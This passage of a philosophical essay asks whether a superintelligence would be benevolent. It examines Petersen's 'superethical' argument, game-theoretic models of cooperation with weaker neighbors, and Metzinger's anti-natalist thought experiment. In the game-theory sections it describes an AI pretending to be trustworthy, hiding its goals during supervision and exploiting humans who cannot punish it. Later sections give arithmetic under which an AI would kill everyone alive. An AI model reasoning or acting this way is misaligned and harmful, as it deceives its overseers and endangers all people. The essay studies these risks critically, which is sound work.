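Petersen then turns to coherence over time. Bostrom thought that Parfit's man, who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays, might be an excellent planner with an irrational goal. Petersen doubts that such a man could plan well, and borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street. A woman named Hortense has the same indifference, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save a little money on anesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes it will no longer be in the future, and that she will be horrified and cancel. To carry out her plan she might have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital, and her Tuesday self will know every detail of the scheme. Her final goal appears to change twice a week, and by Bostrom's own account of goal preservation, a good planner would try to prevent this.

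A coherent agent therefore needs its later selves to share its goals. For software, though, it can be unclear what counts as a later self, because a program can copy itself, run in several places and swap memories with other programs. Bostrom suggests that it may be more useful to tell such minds apart by their goals than by their bodies, and he calls a series of minds with the same goal a "teleological thread". Petersen extends the idea:

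1. The paperclip maker wants its later selves to pursue its goal.
2. There is no sharp line between a later self and a separate descendant that pursues the same goal. Petersen calls both of them "successors".
3. The maker is itself a successor. Its human designers aimed it at their goals, just as it aims its own successors at its goal.
4. To find out what its goal is, it should therefore consider why its designers wanted paperclips. They wanted to hold paper together, so it aims to make useful ones.
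5. The designers are successors too, and no sharp line separates their goals from other people's. This is true even of a mad scientist who built the machine to take revenge on her first boss at an office supply store.
6. The maker therefore has to find a goal that fits as well as possible with everyone's goals, including those that conflict.

Petersen thinks that what the maker does in step 6 "plausibly just *is* ethical reasoning". A superintelligence would be exceptionally good at such reasoning, and so would be "superethical". Sidgwick took egoism seriously because individuals are distinct from one another, and Petersen thinks that software that can duplicate itself weakens this reason.

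Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences would automatically be superethical at about 30 percent. Each step of his argument seems plausible to him, but all the steps have to be true. If an argument had six independent steps, each 82 percent likely, the chance that all six were true would be about 30 percent. His estimate was higher before he read Bostrom's book. He thinks even a 30 percent chance should affect how people spend money on AI safety, since donors could use the same money to save people who are starving now.

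He also makes an exception for simple goals. Programmers might specify a paperclip's alloy, shape and size within narrow tolerances. A machine built to make as many of these as possible would have nothing to learn about its goal, and Petersen concedes that humans would then be in "serious trouble". He is inclined to doubt that so simple a goal could support a superintelligence, partly because a goal may get some of its content from the means of achieving it. A mind with very many means might therefore need a complex goal, but he does not claim to have shown this. If a superintelligence with a simple goal is possible, his argument cannot show that a larger mind must be benevolent, even if all six steps are correct.

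### A coherent Caligula

Hortense is incoherent because she keeps changing her mind, but someone could be indifferent to Tuesdays without changing their mind. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) compares her with two other people. One is Street's character Indy, who becomes so calm every Tuesday that pain doesn't distress him. Petersen accepts that Indy is coherent, because Indy avoids distress on every day of the week.

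The other man's preferences never change. Pain would be just as agonizing for him on a Tuesday, but he consistently gives Tuesday pain no weight, even on Tuesdays. To make sure that no special calm protects him, Chappell imagines giving him a choice between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, with a machine making him think the Tuesday is a Wednesday. He chooses Tuesday. Chappell finds this as irrational as ever, and most people would probably agree. But the man's preferences don't conflict over time, so he does not need to hire any thugs. The paperclip maximizer is more like him than like Hortense, because it wants the same thing every day. Requiring coherence over time would therefore exclude unstable goals, but apparently not terrible goals that stay the same.

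Some Kantian philosophers think that being a consistent agent is enough to make someone ethical. Petersen considers this too controversial to rely on, and cites a counterexample from Gibbard's *Morality as consistency in living* (1999). Gibbard's Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, wants to maximize the suffering in the world, and all his goals fit together. Perhaps no actual human is that coherent, but a superintelligence might be much better than humans at making its goals fit together.

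Petersen's own argument relies on beliefs about successors and predecessors as well as coherence, but it is not clear that these beliefs would improve Caligula. If he were a program, he could agree that no sharp line separated him from his copies, and he would make sure they were cruel too. His goal is also as vague as the paperclip maker's, so he would have to learn what it meant. He might wonder whether pain in a dream counts, or whether a minute of agony is worse than a year of backache. He would study other people's goals closely, because frustrating them would be a good way to make people suffer. He would end up with a more precise goal without becoming any kinder. For the argument to change him, step 3 must give him a reason to adopt his predecessors' goals as well as to understand them.

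### Why a machine would care what its designers wanted

Goal preservation gives the paperclip maker a reason to make its successors want clips, but not a reason to serve its predecessors. If its present goal counts useless clips, switching to useful ones would mean fewer clips overall. So the reasoning behind step 1 counts against Petersen's step 4.

Humans are in a similar position. Natural selection favored whatever led their ancestors to reproduce, and people know this but still use contraception. Petersen (2020) makes this comparison in *Machines learning values*. People find eating, sex and caring for children rewarding, and these rewards lead enough of them to reproduce. But the rewards also point people toward something like happiness, which could "totally subvert" the outcome that nature "intended". He concludes that designers will have to do at least as well as natural selection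 did over eons.

Natural selection has no intentions, so perhaps people can ignore it more easily than a machine could ignore its designers. But a daughter whose parents had her so that someone would take over the farm can know exactly what they intended and still become a dentist. If she feels that she owes them something, that is because she loves them or cares about gratitude.

Petersen could reply that the daughter already has goals of her own, while the maker is still finding out what its goal is, so its designers' wishes would be evidence about that goal. This is the best defense of step 4, and it works well if the machine's starting goal refers to what its designers want. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine has the goal of realizing whatever values Bostrom has written down and put in an envelope. As the machine learns about Bostrom and tries to guess what he wrote, its beliefs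 about the goal improve, but the goal stays the same. It has little reason to hurt anyone in the meantime, because hurting people would probably go against what he wrote.

Engineers have worked on a less fanciful version called *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which a machine observes how people act and infers what they find rewarding. Its designers could then give it the goal of providing that. Such a machine would have a reason to learn what people want and act on it because its designers had made people's wants part of its goal. A machine whose goal was only to make paperclips might instead learn the details of that goal from a dictionary or from the clips in its warehouse.

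Step 5 has a separate problem. A program might be unsure whether a heavily edited copy of itself was still itself, yet be quite sure that a fisherman in Peru was someone else, just as anyone can tell noon from midnight even though there is no sharp line between day and night.

### One coherent goal or many?

Suppose the maker does set out to fit its goal to everyone's. It will need some way to trade them off. Petersen illustrates the difficulty with the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. According to a well-known story, a colleague advised him to apply his own theories, and Raiffa answered, "Come on, Ernest. This is serious." In fact he and his wife scored the two universities on ten objectives. Petersen imagines scores for three:

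| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Plain total | Total with weights 5, 3, 2 | Total with weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 20 | 61 | 69 |

Harvard wins with one set of weights and Columbia with the other, and nothing about either university determines which weights are right. Petersen thinks that some combinations are better than others, because people worry over such decisions as if there were a better answer to find. The Raiffas also tested their choice by acting for a week as though they had made it and seeing how they slept. This worked because they already had feelings about where they wanted to live. A machine weighing billions of people's goals would have no such feelings unless someone had given it some.

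A machine would face the same difficulty if it were unsure of its own goal. Petersen discusses a design that Bostrom adapted from a proposal by Daniel Dewey, in which the machine considers many possible goals and takes a weighted average:

*Û*(*w*) = Σ *P*(*i* | *w*) × *U*ᵢ(*w*)

Here *w* is a way the world might turn out, *U*ᵢ(*w*) is how well *w* satisfies possible goal *i*, and *P*(*i* | *w*) is the probability that *i* is the right goal, given that the world is *w*.

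Suppose the paperclip maker is 99 percent sure that only usable clips count, and 1 percent sure that anything shaped like a clip does. Plan A turns humanity into 10¹² clips that nobody will ever use. Plan B spares humanity and makes 10⁹ usable clips. The result depends on how the machine scores the two goals:

| How each goal scores a plan | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| By the number of clips that count | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹ |
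| As a fraction of the better plan's result | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the first method, the maker kills everyone, even though it is almost certain that its designers would not count the resulting clips. It would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure of this to choose Plan B. With the second method, it would only have to be slightly more than half sure. Both methods are consistent, so someone would need a further reason to choose between them.

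A mind can also make its beliefs and goals fit together by lowering its standards. Petersen gives the example of someone who cannot reach some grapes and decides they never wanted them. He calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking, because the person adjusts the wish to fit the facts. A paperclip maker that found usable clips hard to make might similarly conclude that it had wanted scrap metal in the right shape all along. Petersen cites the computer scientists Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter, who showed that one standard design for a machine that learns its goal from rewards would have a similar incentive. They proposed a remedy but were unsure how generally it would work.

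Philosophers who define what is right as whatever a person would conclude after enough reflection face a related worry. Joe Carlsmith's essay *Why should ethical anti-realists do ethics?* notes that such reflection sounds oddly unconstrained. It could lead a person toward "maximize bricks!" and, if it kept going that way, maximizing bricks would be the right goal. Human reflection rarely ends with bricks, but this may be because humans start with so much in common.

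By 2020 Petersen was giving more weight to a mind's starting point. He gave up his earlier claim that coherence was too formal to be a goal, and allowed that it could be called the "true, final, fixed, unlearnable goal" of a mind that seeks it. He also wrote that no agent could seek coherence purely for its own sake. Coherence has to satisfy goals the agent already has, which might be for food or for images of paperclips.

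He therefore proposed that designers start a machine with many simple goals that together point to a complicated one. If they wanted it to promote human happiness and rewarded it only for smiles, it might fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. If they also rewarded it for laughter, contented sighs, people's own reports, certain brain scans and the absence of coercion, the machine would have more trouble satisfying every signal by a trick, and it might eventually work out that happiness lay behind most of them. Petersen warns that finding the right mixture, which he calls the "recipe problem", would be very difficult, and that designers may have no chance to correct their first error. They would not have to solve this problem if any sufficiently intelligent machine became ethical whatever goals it started with. He now describes his earlier argument as "pretty cold" comfort.

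## A far-sighted mind among weaker neighbors: does cooperation pay in the long run?

A mind that cared about nobody might still treat its neighbors well if it expected to deal with them again. The only butcher in a village may not love his customers, but he doesn't sell them spoiled meat, because he wants them back next week. Many people who expect a larger mind to be kind are probably thinking that a far-sighted mind would see that it does better over the years by behaving well than by grabbing what it can now. This idea is attractive because it doesn't depend on moral facts or shared feelings.

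At best, though, it predicts cooperation, which is different from benevolence. An agent cooperates when it does its part in an arrangement that benefits both sides, whatever its reasons. Biologists use the word even for things that have no reasons. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes cooperation as selfish replicators giving up some of their reproductive potential to help one another, and finds it in genomes and cells as well as in human society. The butcher would be benevolent if he also refused to sell bad meat to a traveler he would never see again.

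### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study such dealings with the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players each choose to cooperate or to betray the other. These are common payoffs, with the larger mind's first:

| | Neighbor cooperates | Neighbor betrays |
|---|---|---|
| Larger mind cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Larger mind betrays | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The letters *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* stand for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. If the players meet only once, each does better by betraying, whatever the other does. Two selfish players therefore get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

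Repeating the game can change this. Suppose the neighbor cooperates until the larger mind betrays it and never cooperates again after that. If δ is the discount factor, the larger mind's choices are worth:

- *R*/(1 − δ) if it always cooperates, because it gets 3 in every round
- *T* + δ*P*/(1 − δ) if it betrays, because it gets 5 once and 1 in every later round

Cooperation yields at least as much as betrayal when the discount factor δ is at least (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*), which is 2/4, or 0.5. When δ is 0.3, betrayal yields about 5.4 and cooperation about 4.3. When δ is 0.9, cooperation yields 30 and betrayal 14.

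So patience helps, but it does not guarantee cooperation. If each player expects the other to betray it, neither gains by cooperating alone, however patient it is. In experiments, more intelligent people tend to cooperate more in repeated games of this kind, but both players in those games can retaliate.

### When the neighbor cannot respond

A much weaker neighbor might not notice a betrayal, or might be unable to stop providing what the larger mind takes. Bees, for example, keep making honey after the beekeeper has taken some.

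Suppose the neighbor has a probability *q* of being able to punish a betrayal, and that if it can, it punishes forever. Otherwise it goes on cooperating whatever happens, and the larger mind can take 5 in every round. Betrayal is then worth

*T* + δ[*qP* + (1 − *q*)*T*]/(1 − δ),

and cooperation pays only if

*q* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(δ(*T* − *P*)).

At a discount factor of 0.99, *q* has to be at least about 0.505 for cooperation to do as well as betrayal. Even with perfect patience, it has to be at least 0.5. A perfectly patient mind compares long-run averages, which are 3 for cooperating and 5 − 4*q* for betraying. If *q* is 0.4, betrayal averages 3.4. More patience can't make cooperation the better choice in that case, because the gains from a successful betrayal also last forever.

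This result assumes that the neighbor either has the power to punish or permanently lacks it. Suppose instead that every betrayal gives the neighbor a new chance to punish. A mind that keeps betraying will eventually be punished, and with these payoffs *q* only has to be at least (1 − δ)/δ for cooperation to be the better choice.

| Discount factor | *q* needed if the neighbor's power is fixed | *q* needed if each betrayal brings a new chance |
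|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.833 | 0.667 |
| 0.9 | 0.556 | 0.111 |
| 0.99 | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

A patient landlord might therefore deal honestly with a tenant who would catch only one false bill in fifty, but patience gives him no reason to be honest with a tenant who could never catch any. Humans facing a superintelligence would probably be more like the second tenant, since they would either be able to stop it or not, and each time it got away with cheating them, it would tend to become stronger.

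Foresight can also make things worse for the weak. Suppose a very patient mind has 100 neighbors, 60 of whom could punish a betrayal, and it can't tell which. Since *q* is 0.6, it cooperates with all of them. A mind that could tell them apart would cooperate with the 60 and exploit the other 40.

A mind that expected to outgrow its neighbors would have even less reason to cooperate, because its discount factor has to include the chance that the relationship continues. If its patience is 0.99 but it expects only a 50 percent chance of still needing its neighbors next round, its effective discount factor is 0.495. It would then betray even neighbors who were sure to punish it.

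Benevolence changes the payoffs. Suppose the larger mind adds *w* times its neighbor's payoff to its own, much as the Possessor did with its partner's hunger in Yoshida and Man's simulations. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3 + 3*w* to it in each round, while exploiting a helpless neighbor is still worth 5. If *w* is at least two thirds, it cooperates even when *q* is zero and it doesn't care about the future. How a mind treats those who can't respond is therefore a good test of whether it is kind or merely prudent, provided it doesn't know that someone stronger is watching.

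### Fox and Shulman's three routes

Fox and Shulman considered three routes from intelligence to good conduct: instrumental motives, lasting benevolent dispositions, and valuing human welfare for itself. They did not trust any of these to produce good conduct without deliberate design.

In a repeated game, the motives for cooperating are instrumental. *Benevolence* (JoshuaFox, 2012), a wiki article that Fox wrote with other editors, says that people cooperate partly because they expect something in return, want a good reputation, or live in a society that punishes misbehavior. The article claims that benevolence is useful to an AI in this way only while humans have roughly equal power. This is a little too strong, because the weaker side needs only enough power to leave the stronger side worse off for betraying it. Most people leave a wasps' nest alone because they might get stung, at least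 until they can call an exterminator.

Someone with a lasting disposition to keep promises, even when breaking one would benefit them more, may get offers that nobody would make to a more calculating person. An agent might therefore gain by becoming trustworthy and staying that way. If a machine did this while it was weak, it might still be trustworthy after it no longer needed anyone.

But other people have to be able to tell that the disposition is real. According to the wiki article, humans can signal altruism only to the extent that they can make their true motives evident. In the repeated game, a machine that becomes trustworthy gets 3 each round, while one that pretends gets 5 if it fools its neighbors and 1 if it doesn't. A very patient machine would rather pretend if it had more than an even chance of fooling them permanently. A larger mind would presumably be better at pretending,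 so this route works best if people can inspect the machine directly instead of judging it by its behavior.

On the last route, cooperation becomes benevolence. In conversation notes published by Open Philanthropy (2016), Shulman suggests that many things humans now value for their own sake may have begun as means to something else. Friendship may be an example. Allies helped our ancestors survive, but people still visit friends who are too ill to help them. A machine that depended on people for long enough might come to care about them in the same way.

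The wiki article calls such a shift unlikely in a sufficiently powerful AI, because the AI would try to preserve its goals. But natural selection and experience led our ancestors to value friendship for itself without their deciding to, and training might likewise change a machine's goals before it could prevent this. This is probably the most hopeful of the three routes, though training could also turn other useful things, such as money or control, into final goals.

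Even Mark Waser, who argued that wisdom implies benevolence, does not rely on wisdom alone. His *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self* warns that a machine self without a good blueprint could threaten humanity's existence. A critical design decision, in his view, is whether to require moral emotions that the machine could modify no more than humans can modify theirs. A machine able to remove these emotions would have to want to keep them until it was wise, even if, as Waser could argue, it would not need them after that.

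### Would people still be worth trading with?

Thompson (2025) uses a simple economic model to argue that a selfish superintelligence would refrain from taking everything from much weaker people under "surprisingly weak conditions". If people could move to a rival superintelligence, competition would limit how badly each one treated them. If there were only one and nobody could leave, it would have what economists call an *encompassing interest* in human output, as a king has in the harvest he taxes. If it had no long-term stake in people, they could still withhold whatever they had not yet produced, so it would do better to trade with them on credit than to rob them.

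A hypothetical example shows how an encompassing interest works. Suppose people produce 100 units a year if they keep everything, and their output falls in proportion to the share the machine takes. If it takes 90 percent, they produce 10 units and it gets 9. If it takes half, they produce 50 and it gets 25, which is the most it can get. People keep the other 25, even though the machine doesn't care about them.

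If robots on the same land could produce 30 units a year, all for the machine, replacing people would reduce total output from 50 to 30 but raise the machine's share from 25 to 30. A machine that cared only about its share would replace them if doing so took few enough resources, while a benevolent one would also consider what people lost.

*Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) makes a similar objection to the general argument that AI would gain more from trading with humans than from harming them. It objects that the argument assumes AI systems would lack the will or the opportunity to eliminate humans and trade with a better partner instead. The paper cites the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses, whose number peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below two million by 1924 as the internal combustion engine replaced them. There was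 always some wage at which all the horses could have stayed in work, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

Fox also used horses to show the limits of instrumental kindness. Cannon replied that the growing influence of the animal rights movement suggests Fox took too narrow a view. This is a fair point, because horses can't punish people or vote, yet many people try to protect them. But the example is better evidence of benevolence than of long-run self-interest. People campaign for horses mostly because they already care about suffering, and a machine might not. Even people's concern for animals has limits, since the same societies that passed laws against animal cruelty also built factory farms.

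Sotala and Yampolskiy report a more encouraging comparison from the economist Robin Hanson. Younger people could join together and take the wealth of retired people who no longer produce anything, but they don't. If humans and AI systems lived under the same property laws, AI systems might similarly let humanity "retire" on a small fraction of the world's wealth. Hanson therefore cares more about whether AI systems obey the law than about their goals.

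However, most young people expect to be old one day, many love someone who already is, and retired people can vote. A superintelligence would not expect to become human. It might still uphold property laws if other AI systems depended on them and could not exclude humans from those laws without making their own property less secure. Humans would then benefit from a balance of power among AI systems.

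The law might still fail to protect people from a much cleverer trading partner. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AI could respect everyone's property while selling them addictive products or talking them into one bad bargain after another, until they had almost nothing left. It could also behave well while hiding its goals through a long period of supervision.

In *Creating a Cooperative Future*, the AI researcher Omohundro (2009) suggests another way for the weak to protect themselves. He expects that entities able to redesign their own bodies will make themselves very complicated when they come into conflict, so that rivals waste resources trying to understand them. He calls the result "Mutually Assured Distraction", and thinks the resources it uses up give both sides a reason to prefer peace. It may favor weaker parties, because some problems are much easier to pose than to solve.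 Multiplying two long prime numbers is quick, for example, but recovering them from the product can take an enormous amount of computing.

In the repeated game, this would reduce the gain from betrayal. If overcoming the neighbor's defenses took away at least 2 of the larger mind's points in each round, betrayal would yield no more than 3, and cooperation would be at least as good even if *q* were zero. So in principle the weak could be safe without being able to punish anyone. But a code protects only what an attacker has to decipher, so a machine could still divert a village's river even if the village encrypted all its messages perfectly.

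### A mind made of many minds

People would be in a different position if the larger mind included them. Heylighen argues that superintelligence will not be a single AI system. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, he uses the term *global brain* for the intelligent network formed by people and the technologies that connect them, and traces the idea to writers such as Herbert Spencer and H. G. Wells.

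*Return to Eden?* (Heylighen, 2013) predicts that within a few decades this network will have practical versions of the attributes people give to God. It would know everything needed to solve our problems, be available everywhere, and provide any product or service at negligible cost. It would also be "omnibenevolent", which the paper defines as aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

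Heylighen expects many small adjustments to improve coordination and reduce conflict over time. In *The Global Brain*, he describes people and devices passing problems, questions and opportunities to one another. A link grows stronger when the recipient benefits from what it carries, and unproductive links disappear. For example, if a nurse asks about a rare drug and a pharmacist in another country answers well, the network sends that pharmacist more such questions.

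This avoids some of the problem of weaker neighbors, since a network made of people can't do without people. But the process he describes rewards usefulness, and not everyone is useful. A man with advanced dementia may have nothing to offer the rest of the network. If links last only as long as they bring benefits, his links will fade unless someone who cares about him benefits from his being well. The greatest happiness for the greatest number would have to include his happiness, but a process that strengthens beneficial links might produce a rich and peaceful society without giving him any weight.

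People might also become a minor part of the network. In reply to an earlier version of Heylighen's argument, Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that powerful AI systems could spread across the internet too. If these systems copied themselves until they made up most of the global brain, they could do things that the people in it opposed. Heylighen lists several dangers on the way to a global brain, including failures that cascade through a highly connected world and a loss of human abilities through passive living. He proposes precautions, including a "global immune system", and remains optimistic.

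The futurist John Smart, a collaborator of the philosopher Clément Vidal, applies a similar idea to intelligence throughout the universe. *The Goodness of the Universe* (Smart 2021) compares the growth of civilizations to the development of an organism. Adults behave more predictably than children, and Smart thinks civilizations likewise become more stable and self-restrained as they mature. He believes that "network ethics and empathy" hold human societies together and increase as the network becomes more complex. He therefore expects machine intelligence to be more ethical and empathic than biological life could ever be.

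Smart admits that there is "little science today to prove or disprove such beliefs". A reader asked what he meant by a network and what evidence there was that networks affect evolution. Smart pointed to the constant exchange among living things, noting that about 10 percent of the human genome came from viruses, and said that biology needs a broader theory than standard neo-Darwinism. When the reader mentioned criticisms of Pinker's claim that violence has declined, Smart defended the claim but said the trend has had more "humps" than Pinker portrayed.

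The history of life may count against Smart's conclusion. He writes that life has never been about the success of individuals or groups, and that well-built networks always progress. If so, a network can thrive while its members do badly. Most species that ever lived are extinct, though life as a whole continues, and a healthy body destroys billions of its own cells every day. A successful network that includes humans could still discard them.

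Smart has another reason to expect that advanced minds would leave us alone. His *transcension hypothesis* holds that as intelligence grows, it moves into ever smaller and denser forms, until it occupies something like a black hole instead of spreading among the stars. A mind that needed so little space might have no reason to take ours. But it could be harmless without being benevolent, and even a very compact mind might need a lot of the Earth's matter and energy to build itself.

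*Morality as Cooperation Part I*, a forum post, makes the more limited suggestion that AI systems living among other agents might work out human-compatible values for themselves. It treats morality as something that emerges when many agents with different goals interact. This may be right about agents that need one another, but a single dominant mind might work out the same rules and find that none of them apply to it.

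### Could an unkind mind last?

Cannon also asks whether a civilization could survive long enough to produce larger minds without becoming more benevolent, but he is undecided. The argument that it couldn't is that technology gives each generation more powerful weapons, so civilizations that remain cruel destroy themselves, and only fairly kind ones last long enough to create a superintelligence.

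If he is right, the pressure would apply mainly to relations among those who can destroy one another. Two nuclear powers may learn to treat each other carefully without treating their prisoners any better. A civilization could also survive through surveillance and strict policing instead of kindness. And kind people could build an unkind machine by mistake, as Bostrom's well-meaning programmers did.

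Cannon's point about changing goals is more persuasive. Fox had suggested that a superintelligence would not adopt kinder goals, because it would lack the competing goals that lead many humans to change. Cannon replies that natural minds and even existing computer programs have competing goals and adjust their behavior to context. A larger mind with mixed motives might well change over time. But whether it became kinder would depend on which motives its circumstances strengthened, and great power over weaker neighbors might not strengthen the kind ones.

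A larger mind with no reason to fear humans might still worry that something older and more powerful would one day arrive and punish those who had exploited the weak. Only a patient mind would take such a distant threat seriously. Suppose punishment has probability *q*, starts *n* rounds after the first betrayal, and again reduces the payoff to 1. Cooperation then does at least as well as betrayal only if *q* × δⁿ is at least 0.5, where δ is the discount factor. With a delay of 100 rounds and a discount factor of 0.99, even certain punishment would not be enough. With a discount factor of 0.999, a probability of about 55 percent would be enough, or just over 2 percent if the punishment reduced the payoff to −95 in each round instead of 1.

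This is the most favorable case for the idea that a long view leads to good behavior, because greater patience makes up for the threat being remote and uncertain. But the stronger mind would have to care how the newcomer had treated humans. If it were merely prudent, it would have little reason to punish anyone on behalf of creatures who could do nothing for it. It might want to know whether the newcomer kept agreements with its equals, but it could learn little about that from how the newcomer treated the helpless. It might avenge humans if it feared a still stronger mind that would want this, but some mind in the series would have to care about the weak for their own sake, or at least be widely believed to.

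The same worry could also lead a larger mind to become as powerful as possible before the meeting. It would then have more use for the land and energy its weaker neighbors need.

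## Metzinger's benevolent superintelligence: what a wide view can leave out

A mind that cared about its weaker neighbors for their own sake would try to do what was good for them even if they could never punish it. But it would have to decide what that was, and might conclude that they would be better off not existing. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger (2017) imagines a superintelligence that reaches this conclusion out of compassion.

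His superintelligence knows more than humans do about everything, including ethics, and humans accept that it does. It is altruistic, respects the values people gave it, and already helps them with political advice. It reasons roughly as follows:

1. People want all sentient beings to be happy, and the superintelligence respects this.
2. It studies living creatures and finds that hardly any of them have lives that are good on balance, or even neutral. They don't notice, because evolution has made them deceive themselves.
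3. It finds that suffering is more than happiness in reverse. Suffering brings an urgent need for change and a sense of losing control, which is why most people think it more urgent to help someone in pain than to make a contented person happier.
4. It concludes that people's own values, once made consistent, put preventing suffering above creating happiness.
5. Nobody can suffer from not existing.
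6. So not existing is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on Earth.
7. Humans can't see this because they have an *existence bias*, a built-in drive to go on existing whether or not it is good for them.

The superintelligence then "decides to act benevolently", and the story ends there. *Anti-natalism* is the view that coming into existence is bad, so people should stop having children, but anti-natalists generally oppose killing anyone. Metzinger later imagines the machine gently explaining its findings and trying to persuade people, and he predicts that humanity would immediately declare war on it. In a German version of the essay, Metzinger (2017) compares the drive that blinds people to what Buddhist philosophers called the "thirst for existence".

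Metzinger wants to show that a mind could reach anti-natalism through evidence and altruism, even if nobody made a technical mistake in designing its goals. He does not predict this outcome or give it a probability. He also does not assume moral realism. Like Petersen's paperclip maker, the machine looks for the most coherent version of goals that people already have. Metzinger even suggests that compassion may be "a very high form of intelligence". If he is right, the hopeful argument may be sound, and humans could still have reason to fear its conclusion.

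### Does suffering outweigh everything else?

Metzinger admits that step 2 "might be false". He cites the philosopher Bruno Contestabile's hypothesis that no world contains more welfare than suffering, and that people think otherwise only because the will to survive distorts their judgment. A larger mind with enough data might seem well able to test this hypothesis.

The machine could test only part of it. Suppose a woman says she has had a good year. The machine might teach her that she spent far more hours in pain or worry than she remembers. But she might see the whole record and still call the year good, because her daughter learned to read and she finished building a boat. To conclude that she is wrong, the machine would need a standard for weighing hours of worry against a finished boat, and the record does not contain one.

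Gloor makes a similar objection in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger's BAAN thought experiment*. He finds existence bias a useful concept and sees many reasons to put reducing suffering first, but he thinks a view that considers only how people feel leaves out their life goals and what gives their lives meaning. He also points out that de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who try to take the same impartial view, suggest that suffering and happiness might be strongly symmetrical.

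The urgency of suffering in step 3 doesn't show that suffering outweighs the good in a life, either. A father will stop reading a story to one child to help another who has scraped her knee, but he doesn't think the scrape outweighs all the stories, or that she would have been better off never being born.

Step 5 is true, but nobody can enjoy not existing either. If a possible person loses nothing by never existing, it is hard to see how they gain anything. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) summarizes the anti-natalist David Benatar's answer, which is that the absence of pain is good even if there is nobody to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is merely not bad. Sidgwick also tried to judge from the point of view of the universe, but he thought, as Torres reports, that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable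 crimes".

Torres sorts views about extinction into three groups. They differ over whether anything is good or bad about humanity's absence, apart from how it comes about:

| View | A machine honestly persuades everyone to have no children | A machine kills everyone violently |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence: only the suffering and early deaths matter | Not bad | Extremely bad |
| Further loss: the lost future matters too | Very bad | Even worse |
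| Pro-extinction: humanity's absence is better than its continued existence | Good or at least better than continuing | A terrible way to reach a better state, for most who hold this view |

Torres, who mostly accepts the equivalence view, would therefore see nothing bad in the peaceful version of Metzinger's scenario if people really were free to refuse. A further-loss theorist would consider it a catastrophe even though everybody in it died of old age.

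Gloor mainly objects that Metzinger has not said enough about how people built the machine. If its designers told it to infer human values from what people do, it would see the great lengths people go to to stay alive, conclude that they value survival, and never call this a bias. The designers could instead tell it to work out what people would want if they were better informed and more consistent, but it could do this in many ways, with different results. Gloor thinks the designers would have to make hard philosophical decisions before the machine could begin.

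One such decision is whether to rule out Metzinger's conclusion in advance. Ruling it out would protect people from a machine that had misunderstood them. But if people ruled out every conclusion they found unthinkable, they would also prevent the machine from correcting their moral blind spots. If slave owners had built such a machine, they might have forbidden it to conclude that slavery was wrong.

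The machine might also have a better option than extinction. In Metzinger's Scenario 2, it changes human brains so that people's lives become good on balance, or helps people get beyond pleasure and pain altogether. Metzinger warns that wild animals would go on suffering even if the machine turned all 7.3 billion people into "vegan Buddhas". Gloor prefers this scenario because far more people could support it, and he would tolerate a little suffering in it. For example, some people's perfect future includes rock climbing, but a machine that aimed only to minimize suffering would have to count the sore muscles and moments of fear against it.

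### How adding up lives could favor killing everyone alive

A benevolent mind might instead expect most future lives to be good and want as many of them as possible. It could then decide to kill everyone now alive for the sake of people who do not exist yet.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines Bostrom's 2013 estimate of the number of future lives. If Earth holds a billion people at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom considered this conservative because it leaves out space travel and digital minds. He used the estimate to argue for preventing catastrophes, but the same arithmetic can also be used to justify causing one.

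Imagine that a machine could painlessly kill all 8 × 10⁹ people alive and raise a new generation from frozen embryos, teaching them from birth to live in peace. The machine calculates that this would raise the chance of the billion-year future by one in a million. The expected gain is

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10¹⁰ lives,

which is two billion more than the number it would kill. If it only adds up lives, it goes ahead, without any ill will toward the people it kills.

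The machine might find a reason to replace the new generation too, since that generation would also have nearly 10¹⁶ lives ahead of it. A commenter on a forum post called *the astronomical sacrifice dilemma* points out that someone who keeps giving up what exists now for something bigger later will never end up with any of it. A machine that planned well would take later sacrifices into account, so it need not keep replacing generations forever, but it has no rule against doing so twice.

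Thorstad thinks calculations like Bostrom's are misleading because they assume that a change in humanity's chance of surviving the whole billion years is small. A billion years is ten million centuries, and to have even a one in a million chance of surviving them all, humanity would need a risk of extinction of no more than about 1.4 in a million per century. Many people who worry about extinction put this century's risk at 15 to 20 percent. People today can probably reduce the risk in this century or the next few, but they have little control over the risk a million centuries from now.

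So suppose that killing everyone would make humanity one in a million more likely to survive this century, but would not change the risk in later centuries. With Bostrom's population of a billion, the expected gain is then about 1,000 lives divided by the risk of extinction in each later century, unless that risk is so low that the billion-year limit matters:

| Risk of extinction in each later century | Expected lives gained |
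|---|---|
| 20% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 100,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 million |
| None | 10 billion |

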